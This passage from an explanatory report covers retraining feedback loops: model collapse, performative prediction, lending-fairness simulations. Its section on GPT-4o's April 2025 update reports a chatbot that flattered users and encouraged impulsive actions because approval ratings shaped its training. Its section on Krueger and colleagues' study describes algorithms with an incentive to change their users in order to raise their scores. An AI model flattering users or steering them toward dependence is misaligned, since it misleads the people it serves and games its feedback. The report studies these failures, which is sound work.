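The Gaussian example and the harsher version of the language-model experiment both discard the old data at every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of adding each generation's output to the existing data instead.

Their mathematical example is a linear regression with d inputs, T data points per generation and noise of variance σ². The first model's expected test error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

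E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is nE₁, because each generation adds its own noise to the errors it inherits. If the data accumulate, it is

E₁(1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds E₁ × π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first model's error. The noise from generation i enters a dataset in which that generation makes up only 1/i of the points, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks by 1/i². After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation.

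Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous training data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Dataset size did not explain the difference. When the researchers used only generated stories but increased their number to match the accumulated dataset, test error still rose, though more slowly.

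Results for other types of data were less uniform. A model that generates the shapes of molecules kept a roughly constant error when data accumulated. For a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and average performance held up much better than with replacement. The faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but no longer seemed to include rare features such as glasses and accessories.

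Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data because they defined model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as collapse because the model had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

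### Mixing and filtering

On the web, people also keep producing new work, and developers often cannot tell it from generated material. Turgeman and Tirer analyse this situation for the Gaussian case. Each round adds a batch of new samples to all the earlier ones. A share r of the batch is real, and the current model generates the rest. The next model is then fitted to all the samples, without distinguishing real from generated ones.

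They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when the sum, over all rounds, of

(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data so far)

grows without limit. With batches of equal size, the second factor is roughly 1/t in round t. Any fixed real share above zero is then enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. The real share can even fall towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A decline in proportion to 1/log t works, but one in proportion to 1/√t is too fast. If no new real data arrive, the error in the mean stays bounded but never disappears, much as in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression.

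However, convergence can be very slow. When more than half of each batch is real, halving the mean squared error of the estimated mean requires roughly doubling the number of rounds, as it does with purely real data. When only 10% is real, it eventually requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 32 in the model.

Developers can try to raise the real share by filtering. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of an imperfect detector. If the detector wrongly rejects a share e₁ of real samples and lets through a share e₂ of generated ones, the real share becomes

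r(1 − e₁) / [r(1 − e₁) + (1 − r)e₂].

Suppose a batch has 100 real texts and 900 generated ones, and a detector misclassifies 20% of each. Filtering keeps 80 real texts and 180 generated ones, which raises the real share from 10% to 31%. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, halving the error would then take about 3 times as many rounds, instead of 32 times as many. But if better generators fool the detector 80% of the time, it keeps 80 real texts and 720 generated ones, and the real share stays at 10%. This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes don't depend on the content. A detector that tends to reject unusual human writing would remove the rare cases that most need protection.

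Filters can also select for quality instead of origin. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) compared random mixing with quality filtering on medical text, with 25% real data in both. A vocabulary of 93 words survived with filtering, compared with 43 without it. The density of medical terms fell to 65% of its original level with filtering and 49% without, so the filter reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

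Generated data can help when correctness is easy to check, as with computer code. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of generated data worked much better than unverified data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset. A developer who generates, checks and uses such data without publishing them has a retraining pipeline, but not a loop through the environment. The same mathematics can apply, but the developer knows which data the model generated and can control their share of the training set.

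Large-scale evidence on repeated training is still scarce. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied mixtures of natural text and either rephrased web pages or generated textbooks at a substantial scale, but for only one round of training.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the growing amount of generated text online will probably not make future models useless, because developers keep old data, add new data and improve their filters. Generative models have continued to improve, which fits this conclusion but also has many other causes. They do expect some rare cases to disappear from models' output, and say that nobody knows how many or how quickly. A developer who monitored only average error could miss this loss, just as average accuracy can hide the fact that non-native speakers are leaving a speech recognition service.

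### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the examples so far, a model's own output becomes training data. Chatbot developers also train on users' reactions to that output. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

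The update involved reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts and training makes answers that score highly on several reward signals more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

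An example with invented numbers shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal for user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 10%, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.77 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The preference flips once approval's weight exceeds one third, even though the scores from each signal stay the same. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

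Several tests failed to stop the release:

- **Offline evaluations** of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests**, which gave the new version to a small number of users, suggested that they liked it.
- **Expert testers** thought that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

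OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward signal because they also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, that tendency can distort both the training and the test.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company's staff acted as a balancing loop that worked much faster than another round of training would have.

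OpenAI's accounts establish that ratings of earlier answers influenced the new model, but not how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused. The company wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the new signal. It also rolled the update back before users' reactions to it could shape a further version, so the episode does not show whether the sycophancy would have kept growing.

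OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, because it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### The incentive to change users

A system that learns from users' reactions can improve its score by serving them better, or by changing which users it has or what they want. Suppose a news service predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for 50 readers and 60% accuracy for 50 others with more varied tastes, giving an overall accuracy of 75%. If its recommendations drive away 40 of the readers with varied tastes, overall accuracy rises to 85%, although the service has not become better at predicting anyone's clicks.

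Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning algorithm will change its users in ways that improve its score. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for what this report calls model-induced shift. An algorithm has an incentive to change its users if doing so would improve its score, and the incentive is hidden if the algorithm does not act on it. Many algorithms evaluate each prediction only by its immediate result, so they are not rewarded for making later predictions easier. Changing the training method can lead an algorithm to act on the incentive, even if the way it is scored stays the same.

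To test for this, they designed two very simple problems. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected squared error in the current round. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance in the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the first number's variance from the next round's error, so it lowers the total whenever that variance is above 0.25.

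The other problem is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the model plays against its own previous choice. Cooperating always lowers the model's score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. A model trained to maximize only its score in the current round should therefore defect.

Models trained in the ordinary way passed both tests, as they almost never pursued the hidden incentive. Models often failed when the researchers added population-based training with large populations. This method runs many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The selection step favors copies that benefit from their own earlier influence, even if none of them was trained to plan ahead.

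Q-learning, another common method, sometimes failed even without selection between copies. In three of the five runs shown for the prisoner's dilemma, the model kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. A model that has been cooperating is usually in the better situation that its earlier cooperation created, so the algorithm can wrongly attribute the resulting reward to its current choice to cooperate. Setting an algorithm to maximize only immediate reward therefore does not guarantee that it will ignore the future.

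Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing people a type of article increases their interest in it, and that users come back less often if the top article doesn't interest them. The first assumption draws on experiments in which people who had seen a fake news story later judged it more accurate. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. At accuracies above 60%, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. The simulation shows that the choice of training method can increase a recommender's effect on users, but not how strong that effect is on a real platform, because the simulation was built so that recommendations would change users.

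To fix this, the researchers tried moving each model to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another model would benefit from any change it made. This greatly reduced the problem in the two simple tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

Krueger and colleagues warn that the same incentive can arise whenever people's feedback trains a model, because one way to get better ratings is to make people easier to please. The GPT-4o incident is evidence of a weaker effect, in which the model moved towards answers that users already tended to reward. In its accounts of the incident, OpenAI reports no measurement of whether the model changed what users wanted.

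Rewarding a model for long-term user satisfaction might discourage flattery that people later regret, but it could also strengthen the model's incentive to change users. A rating given right after an answer leaves little time for changes in the user to affect it, while a measure covering months of use could reward the model for making people more dependent or less critical. To detect this, a developer would have to randomly assign users to different versions of the model and measure their views and habits separately from their satisfaction.

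## Retraining as a search for a fixed point

A hospital that refits its readmission model, a website that refits its house-price model and a developer that trains on generated text all fit each new model to data that the last one influenced. The question of where such a cycle ends is older than machine learning. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern's argument against economic forecasting by showing that some public forecasts can come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument for a forecast of a single number. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows a forecast of ŷ, with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal, where R(ŷ) = ŷ, and a forecast at that point comes true even though people react to it.

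A fixed point of a function is a value that the function returns unchanged. In the earlier hospital example, where care lowers the actual risk to 40% minus half the predicted risk, the fixed point is about 26.7%. The 1954 argument proves that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it. The theory of performative prediction extends the idea to models with many parameters and treats retraining as a search for the fixed point.

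### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) represent the environment's response by a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data record z. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that result from deploying model φ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

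PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ_S is performatively stable if it is the best fit to its own data, so that

Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ.

A team can check for stability by retraining once and seeing whether the parameters change, but this doesn't test for optimality because the current data don't show how people would respond to a different model.

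For example, suppose a video platform estimates how interested its viewers are in cooking videos. Its model has one parameter, θ, which is the estimate of average interest, and the platform promotes the videos with strength θ. Promotion makes people more interested, so a viewer's interest z has a normal distribution with mean 1 + εθ. The platform gains zθ from the promotion and pays θ²/2 for it, which makes its loss

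ℓ(z; θ) = −zθ + θ²/2.

If the average interest in the current data is m, the average loss is lowest at θ = m. Retraining therefore sets θ to the latest average, and the model after θ is 1 + εθ. The stable model, where this changes nothing, is 1/(1 − ε). The performative risk is

PR(θ) = −(1 + εθ)θ + θ²/2 = −θ + (½ − ε)θ².

This has a minimum at 1/(1 − 2ε) if ε is below ½, and no minimum otherwise. The table shows retraining that starts from θ = 0 (no promotion).

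| ε | Successive models | Stable model | Its performative risk | Optimal model | Its performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.3125, … | 1.333 | −0.889 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 1, 1.6, 1.96, … | 2.5 | −3.125 | None | No lower limit |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, … | −5 | −12.5 | None | No lower limit |

Here ε is the loop gain from the discussion of causal diagrams, and an initial change of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − ε). When ε is 0.25, retraining settles on a model worse than the optimum. When ε is 0.6, it still settles, but stronger promotion keeps lowering the loss (for example, to −20 at θ = 10), so there is no optimum unless the platform sets a maximum strength. When ε is 1.2, each change is 1.2 times the one before, so retraining moves away from the stable model at θ = −5.

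### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence, which depends on three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. For each unit of change in the parameters, the distribution moves by at most ε. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
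- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, changes when a data record changes by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss. The slope rises by at least γ for each unit that θ moves away from the best fit.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance. In the video example, the slope of the loss is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1 and the condition is ε < 1.

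The proof compares any two deployed models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that retraining would produce from their data.

1. On the data from φ, the slope of the average loss at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit.
2. The data from θ differ from these by at most ε|θ − φ|. On the data from θ, the slope at G(φ) can therefore be at most βε|θ − φ|.
3. On the same data, the slope is zero at G(θ) and rises by at least γ per unit of distance from it. At G(φ) it must be at least γ|G(θ) − G(φ)|.
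4. Combining the two limits and dividing by γ gives |G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ (εβ/γ)|θ − φ|.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most that ratio. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining therefore converges to the same model from any starting point. Convergence is faster when the ratio is smaller. At 0.25, one round removes three-quarters of the remaining distance, while at 0.95, halving the distance takes 14 rounds, or 14 years for a bank that retrains annually.

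Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. In one of their examples, the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ. Because this loss has no curvature, the best fit is −1 whenever y is positive and 1 whenever y is negative. Unless it starts at θ = 0, retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

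The condition can be stricter than necessary, though, because its constants describe the worst case. In a simulation with 18,357 credit records, Perdomo and colleagues let borrowers adjust three of their ten features, including the number of open credit lines, to look safer to a lending model. They tried full retraining and a version that takes one small step per round. The small steps converged when the borrowers' response was weak, even though no setting met the theoretical condition for that method. When the response was strong, the models did not converge.

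A more serious practical difficulty is that nobody knows ε for a real system. A developer can calculate β and γ from the loss, but ε depends on how people respond to the model. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, no published work has collected a distribution map from real deployments. Researchers instead invent the responses, often adding them to a real dataset.

Neural networks are a further problem because their loss is not convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) let the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters, so two networks with identical outputs produce identical data. This is more realistic, since drivers react to the recommended route, not the network's weights. Their method doesn't need the loss to be convex in the parameters, but it requires stronger assumptions about how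 people respond.

### The gap between stable and optimal

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers performative risk by fitting the current data well, from steering, which lowers it by moving the data to where the loss is lower. Suppose the video platform has reached the stable model, 1.333, with ε = 0.25, and considers changing to 2. On the current data, the change would raise the loss from −0.889 to −0.667. After deployment, however, average interest would rise from 1.333 to 1.5, and the loss would fall to −1. If the platform tested the change only on existing data, it would reject the better model, because such a test measures only learning.

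The size of the gap depends on what the loss rewards. If the platform's loss were half the squared error, (z − θ)²/2, retraining would produce the same sequence of models, but the stable one would also be optimal, because its estimate would be right on average and promotion doesn't change how much viewers differ from one another. The original loss, unlike squared error, rewards the platform for raising interest.

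A model can still lower its squared error by steering outcomes if its predictions affect how predictable people are. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In a version with two equally large groups, a model predicts an event with probability ½ + θ for one group and ½ − θ for the other. The actual probabilities are ½ + (0.1 + 0.25θ) and ½ − (0.1 + 0.25θ). The stable model predicts 63.3% for the first group, which matches the actual rate. The optimal model predicts 70%, five percentage points above the actual rate of 65%. Its average squared error is nevertheless slightly lower (0.230 against 0.232), because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%.

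Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when z changes by one unit. In the video example, L is the highest promotion strength allowed. If that maximum is 3 and ε = 0.25, the limit is 1.5, and the actual distance is 0.67.

This limit can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example much like the video one, but with no initial interest in the videos, so the average of z is εθ. At ε = 0.6, retraining converges to zero promotion, which has the highest performative risk of any model. The same happens in this example whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so a team can't rule out that it has the worst model just because retraining no longer changes it.

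### Searching for the optimum

Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map first and then calculating which model would be best if the estimate were correct. The video platform could deploy θ = 0 and θ = 1, observe average interest of 1 and 1.25, infer that ε is 0.25, and deploy θ = 2. The platform has to know the form of the response, which is a straight line in this example. If interest instead stops rising at 1.3, deploying θ = 2 gives a loss of −0.6, while ordinary retraining would have reached a lower loss of −0.845. Errors in estimating ε also have a larger effect on the chosen model when the response is strong. If the true ε is 0.45, the optimum is θ = 10, but an estimate of 0.46 would lead the platform to deploy θ = 12.5.

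A team that does not know how the environment responds to its model can deploy two similar models, compare their actual losses and move towards the better one. For the platform, a value of 1.2 gives a loss of −0.84 and 1.5 gives −0.94, so it should try a higher value. A model with many parameters needs many such comparisons, each with two deployments. The search is also reliable only if the performative risk is convex, because otherwise it could stop at a local minimum that is not the global one.

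Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining to converge, and if data from a model between two others is no harder to fit than a mixture of data from those two. When the response shifts or stretches the data in proportion to θ, the risk can be convex no matter how strong the response is, as with squared error in the video example.

If the risk isn't convex, the team has to explore more widely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that reduces the number of deployments. After deploying a model, the team sees the whole distribution of data and can calculate how any other model would have performed on it. The only uncertainty is how far the data would move if the team deployed that other model.

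Suppose the platform has deployed a promotion strength of 1.333, which has a loss of −0.889, and knows that ε is at most 0.25. On the current data, a strength of 0.5 has a loss of −0.54. Switching to it could change average interest by at most 0.21 and the loss by at most 0.10. The loss would stay above −0.889, so the platform can rule out 0.5 without deploying it. A strength of 2 has a loss of −0.667 on the current data, but a change in the data could lower this to −1, so it is worth deploying. This method requires a reliable upper limit on ε, which is hard to get without deploying something first.

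### Slower and regularised retraining

A team can also retrain in smaller steps. Suppose viewers get tired of promoted videos, and their average interest is 1 − 1.2θ. Starting from θ = 0, full retraining gives 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.488, and the swings keep growing. If the platform moves only halfway to the new best fit each time, θ goes to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, and settles at about 0.4545. But if interest is 1 + 1.2θ, the change in θ still grows by 10% each round, even with half-steps. Smaller steps can stop a balancing loop from overcorrecting, but they only slow down a runaway reinforcing loop.

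Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare "greedy" deployment, which releases the model after every update, with "lazy" deployment, which makes many updates on data from the same release. Greedy deployment works well when people respond weakly to the model. Lazy deployment needs more data but fewer releases, and it converges faster when the response is strong. With limited samples, retraining can only be expected to get close to the stable model, and the proof by Perdomo and colleagues for this case requires ε < γ/(2β).

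Regularisation adds a penalty for large parameters, which increases the curvature γ. At ε = 1.2, adding a penalty of θ²/4 to the platform's loss raises γ from 1 to 1.5. Each change in θ is then 0.8 times the one before, so retraining converges to 3.33. The penalty also affects where retraining converges. At ε = 0.25, the same penalty moves the stable model from 1.333 to 0.8, further from the optimum of 2, and raises the platform's actual loss from −0.889 to −0.64.

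### Environments with memory

Under a distribution map, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever the team deployed before. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the map describes an equilibrium that the environment reaches after some unstated time. Traffic may adjust to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model treats them.

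In work the survey describes, Brown and colleagues replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution from the current one and the deployed model. A distribution and a model are then stable as a pair if the distribution stays the same while the model remains deployed and the model is the best fit to that distribution. An optimal model has the lowest loss on the data that would eventually result from deploying it forever.

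Suppose that in each period, viewers' average interest moves halfway from its current level to its eventual one. If ε = 0.25 and the platform goes from no promotion to θ = 2, average interest rises from 1 to 1.25, then 1.375 and 1.4375, approaching 1.5. A platform that measured the response after one period would estimate ε as 0.125 and the optimum as θ = 1.33. That model has the lowest loss in the first period, −0.667 against −0.5 for θ = 2, but it does worse than θ = 2 in the long run. Brown and colleagues also propose intermediate models to use before the environment settles.

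This approach works best when the environment's long-run state doesn't depend on its starting state. In the earlier example of two groups that moved apart under the same lending threshold, the long-run data depend on the starting scores as well as the rule, so a single long-run distribution for each rule doesn't describe them.

### Changing people and learning about them

The convergence theorem assumes that a team can see the entire distribution. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study an institution that trains a model on a sample and then uses it on a larger population. In their example, a job centre in Bavaria predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time and gives job training to those at highest risk. If the job training works, it changes the outcomes on which the centre retrains its model. Rodemann and colleagues ask how well the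 retrained model will predict unemployment in the rest of Germany.

They prove upper limits on the model's excess risk, which is its extra loss compared with the best available model for the population. Part of the limit shrinks as the sample size n grows, but another part grows with m/n, where m is the largest number of people in the sample whose data change in any one round. A larger sample doesn't remove this second part if the same share of people's data change. The second part also grows with the number of retraining rounds, exponentially if the loop is strong enough. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until it is launched nationally.

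Rodemann and colleagues call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They illustrate it with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the loss on the population would exceed the training loss by at most 0.30, of which 0.29 came from the changed records and 0.01 from sampling. For comparison, a model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69. The records contained no predictions that people could have reacted to, so the example shows the size of the guarantee but does not measure an effect of predictions. The researchers also simulated giving effective training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, and the guarantee weakened as the share rose.

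A model with a weaker guarantee isn't necessarily less accurate. The result also concerns changes that happen in an unknown way. If the job centre assigned some of the training at random and recorded who received it, it would learn from the changes in people's outcomes how well the training works.

Rodemann and colleagues advise institutions to keep the first model, which was trained before anyone reacted, and use later samples to estimate how strongly the population will respond. This gives the tightest guarantee in their theory, but the theory leaves out recessions and other outside shifts. When those matter, an old model can do worse than an updated one. The emergency department model, for example, did better when it was updated every six months.

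### The urn, the hospital and the generative model

The loops from earlier sections break different assumptions of the convergence theorem. In the urn model of policing with equal crime rates, a district with a share x of the patrols supplies, on average, a share x of the newly discovered crimes. If the department retrained only on a very large batch of new discoveries, the new estimate would equal the old one, so every value of x would be a fixed point. The sensitivity would be exactly γ/β, but the theorem requires it to be lower. The actual urn also keeps its old records, which gives it memory and lets the share of patrols settle at a random value.

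When a visit uncovers crime with probability 10% in district A and 11% in district B, the only fixed points are sending every patrol to A or every patrol to B. The theorem's condition fails again, but retraining still converges to the model that sends every patrol to B. That model is stable because all of its new data come from B and are consistent with it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

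The hospital that offers visits at a predicted risk of 30% breaks the sensitivity assumption in another way. Actual readmissions are 40% when the prediction is below 30% and 20% when it is 30% or higher, so no single prediction comes true. An arbitrarily small change in the prediction can halve readmissions, so no finite ε is large enough. Smaller retraining steps would make the predictions swing across the threshold by smaller amounts, but would not create a fixed point. By contrast, when actual risk falls smoothly by half the predicted risk, the sensitivity is 0.5 and retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees.

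*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that randomised predictions can solve the threshold problem. The hospital could predict 30% for a random half of these patients and 29.9% for the others. Half would get visits, and the overall readmission rate would be 30%, almost exactly the average prediction. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find such predictors even when the response has jumps, as long as predictions affect outcomes but not features. The algorithm corrects its predictor as outcomes arrive, and the final predictor uses one of these past versions, chosen at random, for each case.

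These predictions match the outcomes only if we treat 29.9% and 30% as the same prediction. The readmission rate is 40% in the first group and 20% in the second. The random split would be more useful to the hospital as an experiment, because it shows that visits halve the risk.

A generative model trained only on its own output is similar to the urn with equal rates. With unlimited samples, the next model would match the current one, so every distribution is a fixed point and nothing corrects an error. With limited samples, random errors accumulate, as in the Gaussian example. If a fixed share r of each round's data is real, the loop gain for the estimated mean falls from 1 to 1 − r, and errors fade. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a more general proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining generative models converges if the share of generated data is small enough. Keeping all the old data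 adds memory, which the basic theorem does not cover.

### Stability as a goal

A stable model can still be inaccurate. In an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. A predictor that chooses randomly between 50% and a value just above it is right on average and can be made as close to stable as desired. Its average squared error is 0.25, the highest of any prediction in this example. Always predicting 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time and give an error of 0.01.

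Stability also doesn't mean that a model helps anyone. The retrained model in the radiotherapy example is stable because it fits the survival rates that its own policy causes. Its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the original model when everyone received treatment, so even performative optimality by that measure would favour the policy under which 20 more patients die.

Part of the problem is the choice of loss. A hospital could use one that counts deaths, as Kim and Perdomo suggest for schools that care about graduation. But *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the basic theory also leaves out the case in which nobody deploys a model, so it cannot define the effect of deployment. To measure that effect, the hospital would have to include its earlier practice among its options and find out separately how patients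 fare under it.

Stability still has some value. A doctor who tells a patient about a risk wants the estimate to be right after the hospital has acted on it, and a stable, well-calibrated model can provide that. The hospital also has no reason to keep retraining a stable model while conditions stay the same.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object to equilibrium as a goal. Drawing on experience with models in government, where the system and its environment keep changing each other, they argue that today's best model may not be tomorrow's. They want institutions to respond continuously and to judge a model by whether it improves on current practice. One of their examples is a system for reducing pretrial detention, which its developers compared with the court services' existing rule for setting priorities. The system succeeded because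 it led to a smaller and more equitable jail population than that rule did, whether or not a better model was possible.

This standard is easier to apply than performative optimality and, unlike stability, compares the model with the old practice. However, once the model has replaced the old practice everywhere, the institution can no longer observe how the old practice would perform under present conditions. Responding continuously is also a form of feedback, which can overcorrect or escalate. At ε = 1.2, retraining every week only makes a platform reach extreme promotion sooner. The convergence theory is therefore useful even to an institution that is not seeking equilibrium, because it identifies when repeated updates will amplify their own effects.

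Whether equilibrium is a sensible target depends on how fast the loop settles relative to other changes. Suppose viewers' initial interest in cooking videos rises from 1 to 1.2. At ε = 0.25, the stable model moves from 1.33 to 1.6, and one round of retraining covers 75% of the distance. At ε = 0.95, it moves from 20 to 24, and one round covers only 5%. If initial interest changes every few months and the platform retrains once a year, the model will never be close to stable, and De Unánue and Sobrino's advice is more practical.

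## Simulating a system and its environment before deployment

The theory of retraining depends on how strongly people respond to a model, which is hard to measure before the model is in use. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, point out that a static credit dataset records one lender's rule at one time, so it can't show how people would respond to another rule. They also argue that measuring long-term harm with live experiments would mean deploying rules that the researchers expect to fail. A developer can instead assume a response, simulate the model and its environment together, and vary the assumptions.

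### One round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group improve its credit scores. They compared three lenders. The first only maximises profit. The second must approve the same share of each group, a rule known as demographic parity. The third must approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay, a rule known as equal opportunity.

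Let ρ be the probability that a borrower repays. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points to a credit score and default subtracts 150, so the expected change is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ).

This is positive when ρ is above 67%. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even when ρ is 80%. On average, people between 67% and 80% would gain from loans that the bank doesn't want to make, while those below 67% would lose.

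Suppose a group has 100 members, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The profit-maximising bank lends to the first 20, which raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to the first 40 would raise it by 12, lending to 60 would leave it unchanged, and lending to 80 would lower it by 12. Liu and colleagues call the graph of average score change against approval rate the outcome curve. If the bank approves 80% of a second, much larger group, demographic parity can push the smaller group's approval rate towards 80% too, because the bank would lose more money by refusing good customers in the larger group than by making bad loans in the smaller one.

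Liu and colleagues then used 301,536 credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank lent more cautiously and the average didn't fall. Neither equal opportunity nor profit maximisation lowered it in either case. They also proved that equal opportunity can lower scores under other conditions, but that profit maximisation cannot as long as every loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's expected score.

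### Many rounds of lending

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google simulated many rounds of a similar lending problem (Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). The equal-opportunity lender sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, whose credit scores then fell further behind than under the profit-maximising lender. But the group also received many more loans. Which lender treated the group better depends on whether access to loans matters more than credit scores.

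They also found that a lender can satisfy equal opportunity in every round but not overall. Suppose that in the first year the lender approves 50% of the people who would repay in each group, and in the second year 90%. Group 1 has 100 such people in the first year and 20 in the second, while group 2 has 20 and then 100. Over both years, the lender approves 57% of them in group 1 and 83% in group 2.

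### The five parts of FairSense

These studies compared a few lending rules. FairSense, the tool by She and colleagues, simulates hundreds of combinations of design choices and environmental assumptions to find which ones most affect fairness over time. It is meant for the design stage, and She and colleagues limit it to models that learn from labelled examples in tables. A simulation has five parts:

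- **The model, M,** makes a prediction about each person, such as the probability of repayment.
- **The decision rule, h,** turns predictions into decisions.
- **The environmental state, q,** describes the population at one time, for example everyone's credit score and group.
- **The shift function, S,** changes the state in response to the decisions. It is random because nobody knows exactly how people will respond.
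- **The observation function, P,** selects what the system sees of the state, such as the people who apply this month.

If "~" means "is drawn at random from", one step of the simulation is

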